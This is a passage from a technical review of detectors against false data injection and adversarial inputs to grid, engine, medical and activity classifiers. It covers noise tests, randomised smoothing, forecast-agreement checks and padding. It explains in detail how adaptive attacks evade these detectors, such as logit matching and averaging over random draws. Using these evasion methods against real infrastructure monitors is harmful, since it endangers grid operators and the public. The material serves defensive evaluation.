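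Xu and colleagues partly solve the problem by requiring every bus on a loop of lines to connect to at least one adjustable line. With devices on all 20 lines of the 14-bus grid, their method caught more than 90% of attacks on any single bus except bus 8, when the attack was ten times the size of the noise. Changing the settings cannot protect bus 8 because it connects to the grid by only one line, and any false flow on that line matches some angle at bus 8, whatever the line's reactance.

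Their cheapest layout for this grid uses seven devices to cover every bus except bus 8. An attacker can still shift the two ends of an adjustable line together, for example by falsifying the angles at buses 10 and 11 by the same amount. Xu and colleagues argue that an attacker must know the new settings to coordinate such an attack. That is true if every line is adjustable, but with seven devices the attacker only needs to know where they are. An operator who cannot afford devices everywhere should protect the combinations that remain vulnerable by other means, such as tamper-proof meters.

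### Noticing the change, and hiding it

An attacker who can read the meters can use the operator's test to detect the change in settings, by checking whether genuine readings still fit the old H. In the two-line example, genuine readings of 1 and 2.2 leave a residual of 0.089 against H = (1, 2), about four and a half times the noise. The attacker would notice the change from one pair of readings more than 99% of the time, while the operator would notice the attack only 13% of the time. The attacker's detection rate is higher because the genuine flow is five times the size of the false one.

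An attacker who notices that the grid's settings have changed can stop and study the new ones before trying again. Lakshminarayana and colleagues therefore list hiddenness, along with detection and cost, as a criterion for judging these defences. A hidden moving target defence chooses settings under which the genuine readings still fit the old model. *Blending Data and Physics Against False Data Injection Attack* (2022) explains that the attacker then keeps building false data from outdated knowledge.

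The smallest grid that can show how this works is a loop of three buses. Suppose a generator at bus 1 sends 3 units of power to customers at bus 3, through one direct line and two lines that connect via bus 2. Each line has a reactance of 1. The direct route has half the reactance of the indirect one, so it carries 2 units and the indirect route carries 1. The operator raises the reactance between buses 1 and 2 to 1.2 and lowers the reactance between buses 2 and 3 to 0.8. The indirect route still has a total reactance of 2, so no flow changes and the attacker's test doesn't detect the new settings. But false data based on the old settings that shift the angle at bus 1 add equal flows to the two lines leaving it. Under the new settings, the flow added to the line to bus 2 should be a sixth smaller, and the operator's test can detect that mismatch.

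This change is also free, because the generator's output stays the same. But it stays hidden only while nobody draws power at bus 2. When customers there use power, the two halves of the indirect route carry different flows and the readings no longer fit the old model. The operator of a real grid would have to keep adjusting the settings as demand shifted. Hiding the change also does little against an informed attacker, who will assume the settings have changed even if the readings look normal.

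### Relearning the grid, and changing it faster

Encrypting the commands to the devices hides the new settings in transit, but every genuine reading carries information about them. In the two-line grid, a pair of readings reveals the new ratio to within about 0.05. In the simplified model, an attacker who can rewrite every meter does not need to learn the settings. Multiplying all the readings by 1.1 leaves them consistent with H′, whatever the settings are, although a sudden rise everywhere might fail a check against recent trends.

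The operator's main answer is to change the settings again before the attacker has learned enough. Lakshminarayana and Yau cite research in which an attacker needed 500 to 1,000 readings to learn the 14-bus grid well enough to evade detection. They estimate collecting these would take a few hours at one useful reading every 5 to 10 seconds, so they suggest hourly changes. But 500 readings at 5-second intervals would take only 42 minutes. The estimate also assumes the attacker starts with no model of the grid. An attacker who already has the old H and knows which lines are adjustable has far fewer numbers to find and could probably finish sooner.

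More frequent meter readings do not speed up the attacker's learning in proportion, because the attacker learns from changes in demand and successive readings are nearly identical. Xu and colleagues report that Higgins, Teng and Parisini proposed making the new settings harder to infer by adding small Gaussian variations to the reactances, much like a watermark.

*ROAM* (Haider, Mali and colleagues, 2026) shuffles the identity labels on sensor readings, with a new decision every three seconds, which avoids the need for the slow physical devices.

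### Drawing at random from a pool of good plans

*Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) combines optimised changes with random selection. For each of 1,000 demand scenarios, Xiao and Weng ran Lakshminarayana and Yau's optimisation from random starting points until they had 100 different workable plans. They used 70% of the scenarios to train a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into a finished plan step by step. The model first picks which lines to change, then picks the amounts, and finally corrects the amounts for their combined effect on the grid. Training gave more weight to plans that exposed more false data at lower cost.

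On a 118-bus test grid, the model's plans detected 98.5% of attacks built for the old settings, compared with 95.7% for the original optimisation, at a false alarm rate of 5%. They added $1,700 an hour to generating costs instead of $5,300, and took 0.6 seconds to produce instead of 19.5. The model could outperform the optimisation that produced its training data because it learned from the best of many runs, whereas the optimiser had only one. These attacks falsified measurements across the whole grid at once. The grid's 37 devices can connect to at most 74 of its 118 buses, so an attack on one of the others would still be undetectable.

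The most useful experiment for judging the effect of randomness compared two ways of choosing from the same pool of five plans. One always took the best-scoring plan, and the other drew at random from the workable ones. The attacker trained a neural network on past readings and used it to build false data. As the attacker collected more readings, detection fell fastest with the original optimisation, more slowly with the best-scoring plan, and most slowly with the random draw. The last two methods used the same pool, so the difference between them comes from the random selection.

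However, that attacker learned from readings pooled across many settings. An attacker who used only the readings taken since the latest change would be studying a single set of reactances, so the variety of earlier plans would no longer hinder them. The attacker also had no copy of the diffusion model. An attacker with a copy could generate thousands of possible plans and search for false data that fit most of them, as in an averaging attack. Xiao and Weng leave attackers who recognise recurring settings to future work.

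A pool of plans also helps when operators need some of the devices for their ordinary job of steering power. With about 20% of the devices unavailable, at least one of the five plans remained usable in about 80% of cases, compared with roughly 25% for the single optimised plan.

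## Adding random noise and watching the prediction

Once the readings reach the predictor's computer, software can test them without altering the sensor, the commands or the plant. One such test adds small random noise to copies of the input and checks how the predictor's scores change. The attacker has to choose the input before the software draws the noise, so the open question is whether one harmful input can produce score changes like those of a genuine input for nearly all noise.

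Most adversarial examples depend on a precise combination of small changes. Adding random noise disrupts that combination, so the prediction for an altered window of sensor readings from a failing engine may move back towards "failing". The test uses the scores behind the prediction, so it can detect this shift even if the predicted label stays the same.

If the scores changed linearly with the readings, noise with an average of zero would not change the average score. The test therefore depends on curvature. When an input is at a sharp peak in the wrong answer's score, noise in almost any direction lowers that score. This does not happen where the score is flatter, so an attacker may be able to avoid detection by finding an input there.

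### Measuring the response to noise

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, turned this idea into a statistical test. It uses a classifier's logits, the raw scores from which the classifier computes probabilities. If y is the predicted class and z is any other class, the test starts from the difference between their logits:

f_yz(x) = f_z(x) − f_y(x)

This is negative, because the predicted class has the highest score. The test then measures how noise η changes it:

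g_yz(x, η) = f_yz(x + η) − f_yz(x)

Some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others, so the test standardises each shift by subtracting the average shift for genuine inputs of class y and dividing by the standard deviation of those shifts. It then averages the result over many noise draws and flags the input if the average for any class z reaches the threshold for y and z.

Suppose an engine classifier scores a window 6 for "steady" and 2 for "critical", a difference of −4. With noise, the difference averages −3, a shift of 1. If genuine steady windows shift by 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standardised shift is (1 − 0.2)/0.2 = 4. A threshold of 3 would flag the window, with "critical" as the suggested true class.

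Roth and colleagues tested the method on images, making 256 noisy copies of each image for each type and strength of noise and taking a majority vote across the types. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the test caught 93.8 to 99.1% of standard attacks on three networks, with false alarm rates of 0.2 to 1.4%. On the larger photographs of ImageNet, it caught at least 99.6% on five networks, with false alarm rates of up to 1.9%. Adversarial images lay slightly further on average from the boundary between two classes than genuine images did, which ruled out closeness to the boundary as a simpler explanation for the results.

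In another experiment, the attacker knew about the defence and averaged over 100 noise samples at each step of the attack. The detection rate fell to between 71.4 and 81.3%, with false alarm rates of 2.8 to 4.5%. More than a quarter of these attacks on Roth and colleagues' most accurate network evaded the detector, although they claim that even an attacker aware of the defence cannot evade it.

### Imitating a genuine input

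Two teams soon showed that a better attack could evade the test almost every time. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found the weakness by splitting the average shift into two parts:

average shift = E[f_z(x + η) − f_y(x + η)] + [f_y(x) − f_z(x)]

The first part is large if noise tends to change the classifier's answer. The second is large if the classifier is unusually confident when no noise is added. Averaging attacks reduce the first part but leave the second abnormally high, because they make the classifier as confident as possible in the wrong answer.

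In the engine example, an averaging attack might produce a difference of −15 without noise and −10 with it. The prediction is still wrong by a wide margin after noise is added, but the shift of 5 is far larger than the 0.2 shift of a genuine window, so the test flags the input. An attacker who aimed for −4 without noise and −3.8 with it would pass the test, because the shift would be only 0.2.

Tramèr and colleagues attacked the test by choosing a genuine image from another class and altering the attacked image until its logits matched those of the genuine one. On the network where Roth and colleagues had reported 71.4% detection, the test detected 17% of these attacks with one type of noise. With ten types it detected only 10%, because each check had to be more lenient to keep false alarms down. When Tramèr and colleagues also matched the logits under noise, by averaging over random draws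 of the noise, the detection rate fell to zero and every attack fooled the classifier.

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran had independently reached much the same result in *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019). Their attacker first records the average logits of genuine images in each class, with and without noise, then alters an image until its logits match both averages for the chosen wrong class. The table shows how often the test caught each attack on CIFAR-10 at a false alarm rate of 5%. The noise level is the standard deviation of the noise on a pixel scale from −1 to 1.

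| Noise level | Standard attack | Averaging attack | Imitation attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 55.4% | 51.8% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 48.8% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 98.4% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 98.6% | 88.2% | 0.0% |

The test flagged fewer than 5% of the imitations, a lower rate than for genuine images.

Hosseini and colleagues also tried to repair the detector by training a small neural network to recognise imitations from their logits. The network caught 62.7% of them, again at a 5% false alarm rate. An attacker who optimised against it cut the detection rate to 1.7%. After 25 rounds of retraining on the latest attacks, the network still caught only 2.9% of imitations from a new attack.

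Keeping the noise secret gave the test very little protection. Averaging 256 draws shrinks the random variation to a sixteenth of that in a single draw, so the result is nearly fixed and the attacker can calculate it on a private copy. Using fewer draws would make the test less predictable, but the imitation attack brings the noisy copies close to the genuine profile, so there would be little to detect in any one draw.

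Attacks also defeated a noise test combined with a different kind of check. A 2019 detector by Hu and colleagues required an input to withstand noise and to lie within a few attack steps of another class, as genuine images do. Tramèr and colleagues built an adversarial image that the classifier mislabelled with very high confidence, then blended it with the original until they found a mixture that met both conditions. The attack reduced the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero and never triggered the detector.

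Tramèr and colleagues expected their attack on Roth's test to fail when the classifier had been adversarially trained, because matching the logits of another class is much harder on such a classifier. They left open whether some other attack would succeed against this combination.

### Noise tests since 2025

*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) applies the same idea to classifiers that decide whether chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and photographs of the retina show disease. The detector adds Gaussian noise to an image at a level of 3% and compares the classifier's output before and after. It flags the image if the change is more than twice the standard deviation of the changes in genuine images.

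Across three networks, three sets of images and four attacks, the detector caught 94.8% of adversarial images on average, with a false alarm rate of 3.0%. The lowest detection rate was 81.7%, for a one-step attack on retinal photographs. All four attacks are standard methods that do not imitate a genuine image's response to noise. The 2019 test also did well against such attacks, so these rates are a poor guide to how well the detector would work against an attacker who knows about it.

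*Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (2026) studies robots that predict future video frames and act on them. The model generates these frames by removing noise in steps. The detector measures the size of the model's output for the frames at low noise levels, which is larger when an attack has corrupted them. At a 5% false alarm rate, it caught 62% of the smallest attacks tested and all of the larger ones. The paper also tests an attacker who knows about the detector and maximises the damage to the frames minus a weighted detection score. As the weight increased, the attack escaped detection but also stopped corrupting the frames.

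The paper concludes that the defence holds. Its evidence is better than a detection rate against standard attacks, but it comes from one form of attack. Tramèr and colleagues warn that attacks which add several goals together are hard to optimise and can fail for that reason alone. Logit matching succeeded against Roth's test because it gave the attacker a single, simpler goal.

*Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data* (2025) reports that standard attacks leave noticeable artefacts in time series, and presents one that evades human observers and anomaly detectors. A noise test might therefore catch standard attacks on sensor data only because they are crude. *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* (2025) adds random noise to time series but averages the predictions instead of flagging attacks. The predictions diverge more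 on difficult inputs, so a detector could use their spread as a warning, as with the ten engine predictions of Zhou and colleagues.

### A guarantee from noisy votes

Randomised smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies that Lucas and colleagues tested, limits what an attacker can do without trying to recognise an attack. If the majority is large, nobody can overturn it with a small change to the input, and a formula gives the size of change that would be needed:

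R = (s/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here s is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise in each reading, pA is the share of noisy copies that vote for the winning class, and pB is the share for the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. R is a distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the readings. With s = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1,

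R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

No change shorter than 0.64 can alter the winner.

*Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) credits the method to a 2019 paper by Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter, and states a bound from which the formula for R follows. Moving the input by a distance d moves all its noisy copies by d. Whatever the shape of the classifier's boundary, this cannot reduce the winner's share below Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/s) or raise the runner-up's above Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/s). Setting these two limits equal and solving for d gives R. In the example, both limits reach 50% when d is 0.64.

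The guarantee covers every change shorter than R, even if the attacker knows the predictor, the noise level and the voting rule. Making the input look genuine does not help the attacker, because the vote does not depend on whether it looks genuine.

A working system can only estimate the vote from a limited number of copies, so an attacker who keeps retrying may win by chance. An attacker who moves the input by 0.32, half the limit, could reduce the winner's share to 74% and raise the runner-up's to 26%. A vote of 1,000 copies would almost certainly still pick the right winner. In a vote of ten, the runner-up would win outright about 2.4% of the time, so an attacker who tried 50 times would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. Lucas and colleagues' persistent attackers benefited from this kind of random error. The random noise also has to be unpredictable.

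For sensor data, R covers only a small change per reading if an attacker alters every reading. A window of 21 engine sensors over 50 cycles contains 1,050 readings. If an attacker moves all of them by the same amount, the total distance is √1,050, or about 32, times that amount. An R of 0.64 therefore covers a change of 0.64 to one reading but only 0.02 to every reading. If the software has scaled the readings to a standard deviation of 1, the defence adds noise of half a standard deviation to cover a change of 0.02 standard deviations in every reading.

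### Certifying an anomaly detector

Liu and colleagues apply smoothing to anomaly detectors, which score each window of a time series and raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Attackers might want to hide a real fault from such a detector or trigger a false alarm.

Anomaly scores have no upper limit, so a few extreme ones can distort an average. The method uses the median score of the noisy copies instead. If an attacker moves the window by a distance r, the new median must lie between two percentiles of the original scores:

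Φ(−r/s) and Φ(r/s)

With s = 0.5 and r = 0.5, the percentiles are the 16th and 84th. No change of up to 0.5 can cause a false alarm if the 84th percentile is below the alarm threshold, or suppress a real one if the 16th is above it. The software removes some of the noise from 1,000 noisy copies, then estimates the percentiles with 99.9% confidence. It works with an existing detector without retraining.

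#### Allowing for shifts in time

Euclidean distance is a poor measure of how much a time series has changed. Delaying a spike by one reading turns 0, 0, 5, 0, 0 into 0, 0, 0, 5, 0, which keeps the same shape but gives a distance of about 7. Dynamic time warping (DTW) stretches and compresses time to align two series before comparing them, so it gives a distance of zero here. Attackers have used such changes in timing, and a certificate that covers Euclidean distances up to 0.64 offers no protection against a change of 7.

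To convert an ordinary radius r into a DTW radius, Liu and colleagues use a standard lower bound on DTW distance. For each reading, they find the highest and lowest values within four readings on either side. The larger gap between the reading and those values is its slack, the most it could change through a shift in time alone. Let D be the square root of the sum of all the squared slacks, and M the largest slack. Their DTW radius is

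e = 0 if r ≤ D, and √(M² + r² − D²) − M if r > D

The first case rules out many windows. With 1,000 copies and s = 0.5, r cannot exceed about 1.23 even if all the scores agree. The series with the spike has a D of about 11, so it gets no certificate. Only fairly flat windows get one, although time shifts matter most in windows that change quickly.

The radius in the second case seems too large. The proof assumes that the smallest DTW change that moves a series beyond distance r comes from pushing one reading past its slack, but spreading the push over many readings gives a smaller one. For example, if 50 readings rise by 0.025 each time, every slack is 0.1 and D is 0.71. With r equal to 1, the formula gives a DTW radius of 0.61. If every reading is then raised by 0.15, the DTW distance is only about 0.47, within that radius, because most of the rise looks like a shift in time. But the ordinary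 distance is 1.06, outside the range that the noisy copies guarantee. A radius of r − D, which is 0.29 here, would be safe. This correction would reduce the radii in the paper but not the number of windows with a certificate.

#### Results and costs

Liu and colleagues tested three detectors on eight public datasets, including telemetry from a NASA satellite and a Mars rover, five weeks of load figures from 28 servers, and credit card data. The share of windows with a certificate ranged from 11% to almost 100%. On the satellite data it was 51 to 54%, with average radii of about 0.04 to 0.05. On water data, one detector certified 99.5% of windows with an average radius of 0.19, without losing accuracy. Three of the largest radii in the paper are above 2.2, which the stated settings cannot produce, so those runs may have used different settings.

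A detector can have a high share of certified windows, meaning its decisions are stable, and still be almost useless. The detector with the highest share, 99.86%, had an F1 score of 0.003 on the credit card data. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies found, and a perfect score is 1.

The next table gives the F1 scores of one detector under an attack with a DTW budget of 1.0. This budget is more than four times the detector's average certified radius on any of the datasets, so the scores are experimental results, not guarantees.

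| Dataset | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | Attack, ordinary smoothing | Attack, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars rover | 0.896 | 0.694 | 0.672 | 0.784 |
| Servers | 0.575 | 0.253 | 0.392 | 0.464 |
| Water | 0.516 | 0.240 | 0.423 | 0.525 |
| UCR-1 (a single series) | 0.682 | 0.084 | 0.761 | 0.948 |

The new method did best on all four. The improvement presumably comes from using the median and removing some of the noise, because the DTW calculation only works out a radius after the detector has decided. The scoring also inflates every method's results, because one alarm anywhere in an anomalous stretch counts as finding the whole stretch.

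The main drawback is computing time, since the detector has to score 1,000 copies of each window. An engine monitor that runs once per flight could easily do this, but a brake controller probably could not. Adding noise can also reduce accuracy. On the server data, raising the noise level from 0.5 to 2 increased the average radius from 0.08 to 0.46 but cut the F1 score from 0.62 to 0.32. The share of windows that could be certified fell from 93% for windows of 10 readings to 41% for windows of 200.

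### Changes that a certificate does not cover

A certificate limits how much an attacker can change a detector's decision with small alterations, but it does not prevent physical attacks in general. A flame held to a temperature sensor can move the readings far beyond any of these radii. A replayed recording may be far from the true readings and still be certified as a normal window, because all the windows close to it look normal too.

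The certificate also treats each window separately, while a real detector uses overlapping windows and an attacker can disturb many of them at once. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) shows this on readings from beam-loss sensors at a particle accelerator, where a single small disturbance over a short stretch of the series changed the classifier's answer in successive windows. Waiting for several windows to agree before acting would therefore protect an operator less than it seems to.

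Certifying the detector can be the wrong goal when adversarial data targets a separate predictor. If a genuine engine window is certified as normal within a radius of 0.5, the detector will almost certainly raise no alarm for any change smaller than 0.5, including changes that would ruin the estimate of remaining life. The certificate is useful against someone who wants to hide or fake a fault, but it does not help expose small changes aimed at the predictor.

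A designer worried about those changes can smooth the predictor itself, because the percentile bound works for any number that software calculates from the readings. Suppose the noise level is 0.5, and the 16th and 84th percentiles of the life estimates from the noisy copies are 60 and 85 cycles. No change shorter than 0.5 can move the median estimate outside that range. If the engine is safe to fly with 60 cycles left, the planner can accept the estimate without knowing whether someone has made such a change.

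## Dropping, resampling or shifting readings at random

Software can also disrupt an attacker's precise combination of small changes without adding noise. It can remove some readings from a series, move the readings to different inputs or ignore some of the sensors.

### Comparing forecasts from shortened series

*Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to energy forecasting models that accept series of any length, such as TimeGPT (a commercial service) and TimesFM (a public model from Google). Both can forecast from an operator's recent readings without training on that operator's data.

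The ILID detector makes shortened copies of a series, such as one from the odd-numbered and one from the even-numbered readings. It gets a forecast from each copy and checks whether the forecasts agree. A genuine series has the same trend in every copy, so its forecasts should be similar. An attacker's change is tuned to the full series, so it should affect each copy differently.

ILID measures agreement by Pearson correlation, which is 1 if two forecasts rise and fall in exact proportion and close to 0 if they are unrelated. With more than two copies, it averages the correlations between pairs. It flags the series if the result is below a threshold that the operator sets using only genuine series.

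One test used TimeGPT on ETTh2, a dataset with two years of hourly oil temperatures from electricity transformers in China. Each series had 480 readings, which ILID split into two copies of 240. Ma and colleagues used 66 genuine series to set the threshold, allowing one false alarm, which put it at the second-lowest correlation, 0.915. They then tested 66 more series, each in a genuine and an altered version. One genuine series scored below 0.915 and two altered ones did not, so the false alarm rate was 1.5% and the miss rate 3.0%.

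With so few series, the true rates could be very different from the measured ones. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04% to 8.2% for false alarms and from 0.4% to 10.5% for misses. Even these ranges are too narrow, because they assume independent series. Two years contain about 17,500 hours, enough for only 36 separate series of 480 readings, so the 132 series must overlap heavily. The test half has enough data for about 18 separate series. A detector that made no errors on 18 independent series could still have an error rate of 15%.

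The results for other models and datasets also varied. The operator's target for false alarms was between 0.7% and 1.5% in every row of this table.

| Forecaster | Data | Readings in series | Readings in each copy | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeGPT | Transformer temperature | 480 | 240 | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| TimeGPT | Illinois demand | 480 | 240 | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| TimeGPT | Romanian consumption | 720 | 360 | 0.0% | 7.3% |
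| Time-LLM | Transformer temperature | 168 | 56 | 7.2% | 8.7% |
| TimesFM | Transformer temperature | 256 | 85 | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| TimesFM | Illinois demand | 256 | 85 | 3.9% | 1.0% |

Ma and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the altered series that escaped detection did not make the forecast worse. The others made it worse, and in one case the average error tripled.

The check is cheap. With two copies, each forecast takes three calls to the forecasting service instead of one, which raises the cost from about one cent to three at the price paid for TimeGPT.

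#### What the correlation misses

Pearson correlation ignores differences in level. Forecasts of 40, 42 and 44 degrees have a correlation of 1 with forecasts of 50, 52 and 54, although they are 10 degrees apart. In one test on the Illinois data, replacing correlation with a distance-based measure cut the miss rate from 6.8% to 1.0% and the false alarm rate from 1.0% to zero. A distance-based measure seems safer, although Ma and colleagues take this result as evidence that the choice of measure matters little.

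Any measure of agreement between the copies will miss false data that affect them all in the same way. If an attacker adds five degrees to every reading, the forecasts from all the copies will probably rise by about five degrees and still agree. A replayed recording also passes, because its copies agree as well as copies of the original readings did.

Using more copies also lowers the correlation between their forecasts, because copies that start an hour apart produce forecasts that are an hour out of step. For a pure 24-hour cycle, this alone limits the correlation to about 0.97 with two copies, and to an average of about 0.89 with four. It probably helps to explain why the threshold for the transformer data fell from 0.915 with two copies to 0.787 with four, which gives an attacker more room to alter readings without being detected.

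### Attacks that ILID has not faced

Ma and colleagues claim that ILID's randomness protects it from attackers who know how it works. They argue that an attacker cannot predict how long the copies will be, how the operator will sample the readings, or which pairs of forecasts the operator will compare.

In most of their experiments, however, the copies took every second, third or fourth reading. ILID can instead build each copy from a random 60% of the readings. A series of 480 readings has more than 10¹³⁸ possible copies of this kind, far too many for an attacker to guess which will be used, but an averaging attack can be made without knowing this.

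Choosing which pairs of forecasts to average adds little protection. Four copies give six pairs, and Ma and colleagues count 63 ways to choose among them, but an attacker who makes all four forecasts agree closely will pass all 63 checks.

Ma and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker using an existing sparse attack, which altered only 40% of the readings in each series. The miss rate was 1.0%, compared with 1.9% when the attack altered every reading. These percentages imply about 103 test series, so the two rates differ by one missed series. Ma and colleagues suggest that sparse attacks are easier to detect because each altered reading has to change more, so leaving some of them out has a larger effect.

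The sparse attack and the paper's other attacks, including three that used TimesFM's own gradients, target only the forecast from the full series. None of them tries to make the copies agree, so the low miss rates are weak evidence of how well ILID would detect false data designed to pass it.

Such an attacker would look for a change d that solves

maximise L(f(x + d)) subject to s_r(x + d) ≥ τ_r for nearly all r

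Here f(x + d) is the forecast from the full altered series, L is its error, r is the sampling choice, s_r is the agreement between the copies under that choice, and τ_r is the threshold. The attacker would also have to keep the change to each reading within some limit.

This attack might work for two reasons. First, the odd-numbered and even-numbered copies have no readings in common, so the attacker can adjust each forecast without disturbing the other. Second, ILID compares the copies' forecasts with each other but not with the full-series forecast that the operator uses, so the copies could agree on a correct forecast while the full series produced a false one. But the same readings have to satisfy all these conditions at once, which might leave the attacker too little freedom to do much damage.

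An evaluator could settle this by running two versions of the attack on TimesFM. In one, the attacker would know the sampling choice, and in the other, ILID would draw a new one after receiving the series. If both attacks failed, ILID would be a strong detector even without secrecy. If only the attack on the new draw failed, the protection would come from the randomness. If both succeeded, ILID would offer little protection against an informed attacker.

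### A fixed seed is not a fresh draw

Ma and colleagues write that the random choices stay fixed once the operator has made them, as when a programmer sets a random seed. A seed is a number from which software generates apparently random choices, and the same seed always gives the same choices. Researchers fix the seed so that others can reproduce their results, but fixing it in a working detector turns a random check into a deterministic one with a secret setting.

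Suppose an operator can choose between four sampling settings, and an attacker can build a series that passes under any one of them but not the other three. If the operator always uses the same setting, the attacker can try the four in turn, setting off 1.5 alarms on average before finding the right one, and every later attack passes. If the operator draws a new setting at random for each series, every attempt has a 25% chance of passing, so getting 20 false series through would take about 80 attempts and set off about 60 alarms.

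A detector that starts from the same seed at every restart repeats the same sequence of random draws, so an attacker with a copy of the software can predict them all. A fixed seed can be hard to notice because the draws may still differ from one reading to the next. The operator can avoid this problem by taking each draw from the operating system's secure random number generator. Saving the draw with the result after the decision is made lets an engineer reproduce the check later.

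### Moving measurements within a longer input

Li and colleagues use new random draws in their neural network for detecting false data in power grids. In a simulated grid with 118 buses and 186 measurements, the network without randomisation detected 98.6% of ordinary false data but only 0.9 to 18.9% of false data adjusted to evade it.

Their defence gives the network more inputs than there are measurements and fills the spare ones with zeros. For each new set of measurements, the software puts a random number of the zeros before the measurements and the rest after them. With 186 measurements and 188 inputs, for example, the measurements can start at input 1, 2 or 3. The network trains on inputs padded in the same way, so it learns to recognise false data at any position.

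With m measurements and P inputs, there are P − m zeros. Anywhere from none to all of them can go in front, which gives P − m + 1 positions. If an attacker prepares false data for one position, the software picks that position with probability 1/(P − m + 1). If the network detects the data at every other position, the detection rate is

1 − 1/(P − m + 1)

This is 50% for 187 inputs, 90% for 195 and 99% for 285.

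The formula assumes that false data built for one position never work at another. Let t be the share of attacks that do transfer to a different position. The detection rate is then at most

(1 − t)(1 − 1/(P − m + 1))

With t = 20% and 285 inputs, it falls from 99% to 79%. Using 1,185 inputs, which gives 1,000 positions, would raise it only to 80%. Once there are more than a few positions, reducing transfer matters much more than adding zeros.

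Some transfer is likely, because the network has learned to treat the same measurements alike wherever they appear. In the simulations, detection rose sharply with the first one or two zeros, then more slowly, and then levelled off. Li and colleagues say that the results did not strictly follow the formula and attribute this to transfer. Even so, padding kept detection high in all their tests, while adversarial training left it between 5.9 and 69.3%.

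The network's ordinary errors also limit how well padding can work. With padding, it detected about 95% of unadjusted false data, so a 99% detection rate for adjusted data would be surprising. Padding also lowered its overall accuracy from 98.9% to about 96%. Since half the test data were genuine, these figures imply that the false alarm rate rose from about 0.8% to 3%. A control room that receives measurements every four seconds would get about 27 false alarms an hour instead of 7.

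Some of the attacks that still got through contained more false data than before. An operator should therefore consider how much damage the remaining attacks can do, as well as how many there are.

#### An attack on every position

The simulated attacker knew the grid, the network and the padding rule, but not which position the software would draw. Each attack was built for a single position. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could instead build false data to work at several positions. They did not test this, but expected it to take more effort and make the attack less effective.

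The extra effort looks small. With 285 inputs there are only 100 positions, so the attacker can average over all of them instead of sampling. The network has about 46,000 weights, and an ordinary computer can calculate its gradient at 100 positions in a fraction of a second. Making the false data fit the grid's model may be harder, but the attacker already has to do that when attacking one position.

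Because the network is small, the control room could also run it at all 100 positions, instead of drawing one in secret, and treat disagreement among the results as a warning. There would then be no random draw to protect, and an attack that worked at only a few positions would stand out.

Riya, Hoque and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects of False Data Injection Attacks in Power Grid*, extend the method to grids with 14, 30, 118 and 300 buses. Small grids need proportionally more padding. The 14-bus grid has only 20 measurements, so allowing 100 positions for them would require 119 inputs, 99 of them zeros. To keep the network accurate, they train it on several padded versions of each set of measurements. They test three attacks based on different kinds of noise, but none that averages over the positions.

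### Leaving out each group of sensors in turn

An attacker who controls only some of the sensors cannot influence a prediction made from the others. *Detection of Sensors Used for Adversarial Examples against Machine Learning Models* (Kurniawan, Ohsita and colleagues, 2023) uses this fact to detect attacks and identify the sensors used in them.

The example system recognises 12 activities, such as walking and cycling, from devices on a person's chest, wrist and ankle. The attacker controls every sensor on one device. The defender doesn't know which device that is, but knows which sensors share a device and could therefore be compromised together.

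The classifier can work with some of its sensors missing. It sets their readings to zero and gives the rest more weight. During training, the software leaves out readings at random, so the classifier learns to handle gaps. It also learns to give high scores to several activities if the remaining readings cannot distinguish them.

To check a prediction, the detector runs the classifier with all the devices and records every activity that scores above a threshold α. It then reruns the classifier, leaving out one device at a time. If a recorded activity's score falls by more than a second threshold, β, the detector raises an alarm and marks the omitted device as suspicious. For example, if "running" scores 0.9 with all three devices but only 0.1 without the wrist device, the wrist device is probably the source of the false reading.

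The detector could catch more than 97% of successful attacks with a false alarm rate of no more than 6%. It was less reliable at identifying which sensors were compromised. It marked 92% of the compromised sensors, but 28% of those it marked had not been compromised. Operators should therefore inspect a marked sensor before replacing it.

Although the training is random, the detector always leaves out the chest, wrist and ankle devices in turn. The method doesn't depend on keeping this secret, because an attacker who controls the wrist device can't control what the classifier predicts from the chest and ankle readings.

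#### Activities that the other sensors confuse

The attacker can still choose a false activity that fits the other sensors' readings. Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata (2024), in *Toward robust systems against sensor-based adversarial examples*, measured how often this is possible. For each pair of activities, they left out one device and recorded the average score for the wrong activity. Without the ankle device, people walking scored 0.91 for climbing stairs, and without the wrist device, people sitting scored 0.97 for standing. Most other pairs scored close to zero, so an attacker with only one device would find it very hard to pass one of those activities off as the other.

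In the 2023 experiment, the detector nevertheless identified the ankle device as the source of every successful attack that made walking look like climbing stairs. But Kurniawan and colleagues had trained the attack only to fool the classifier when it used all its sensors, and the false score may have been high enough for the drop to be detectable. An attacker who aimed for a false score of about 0.91 would cause almost no drop.

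The first threshold, α, can create another gap. In some of the 2023 runs, α was 0.7, while the system counted an activity as recognised at any score above 0.6. An attacker who aimed for a score of 0.65 would have changed the recognised activity without triggering a check. The operator should set α no higher than the score at which the system acts.

### What a secret random subset would add

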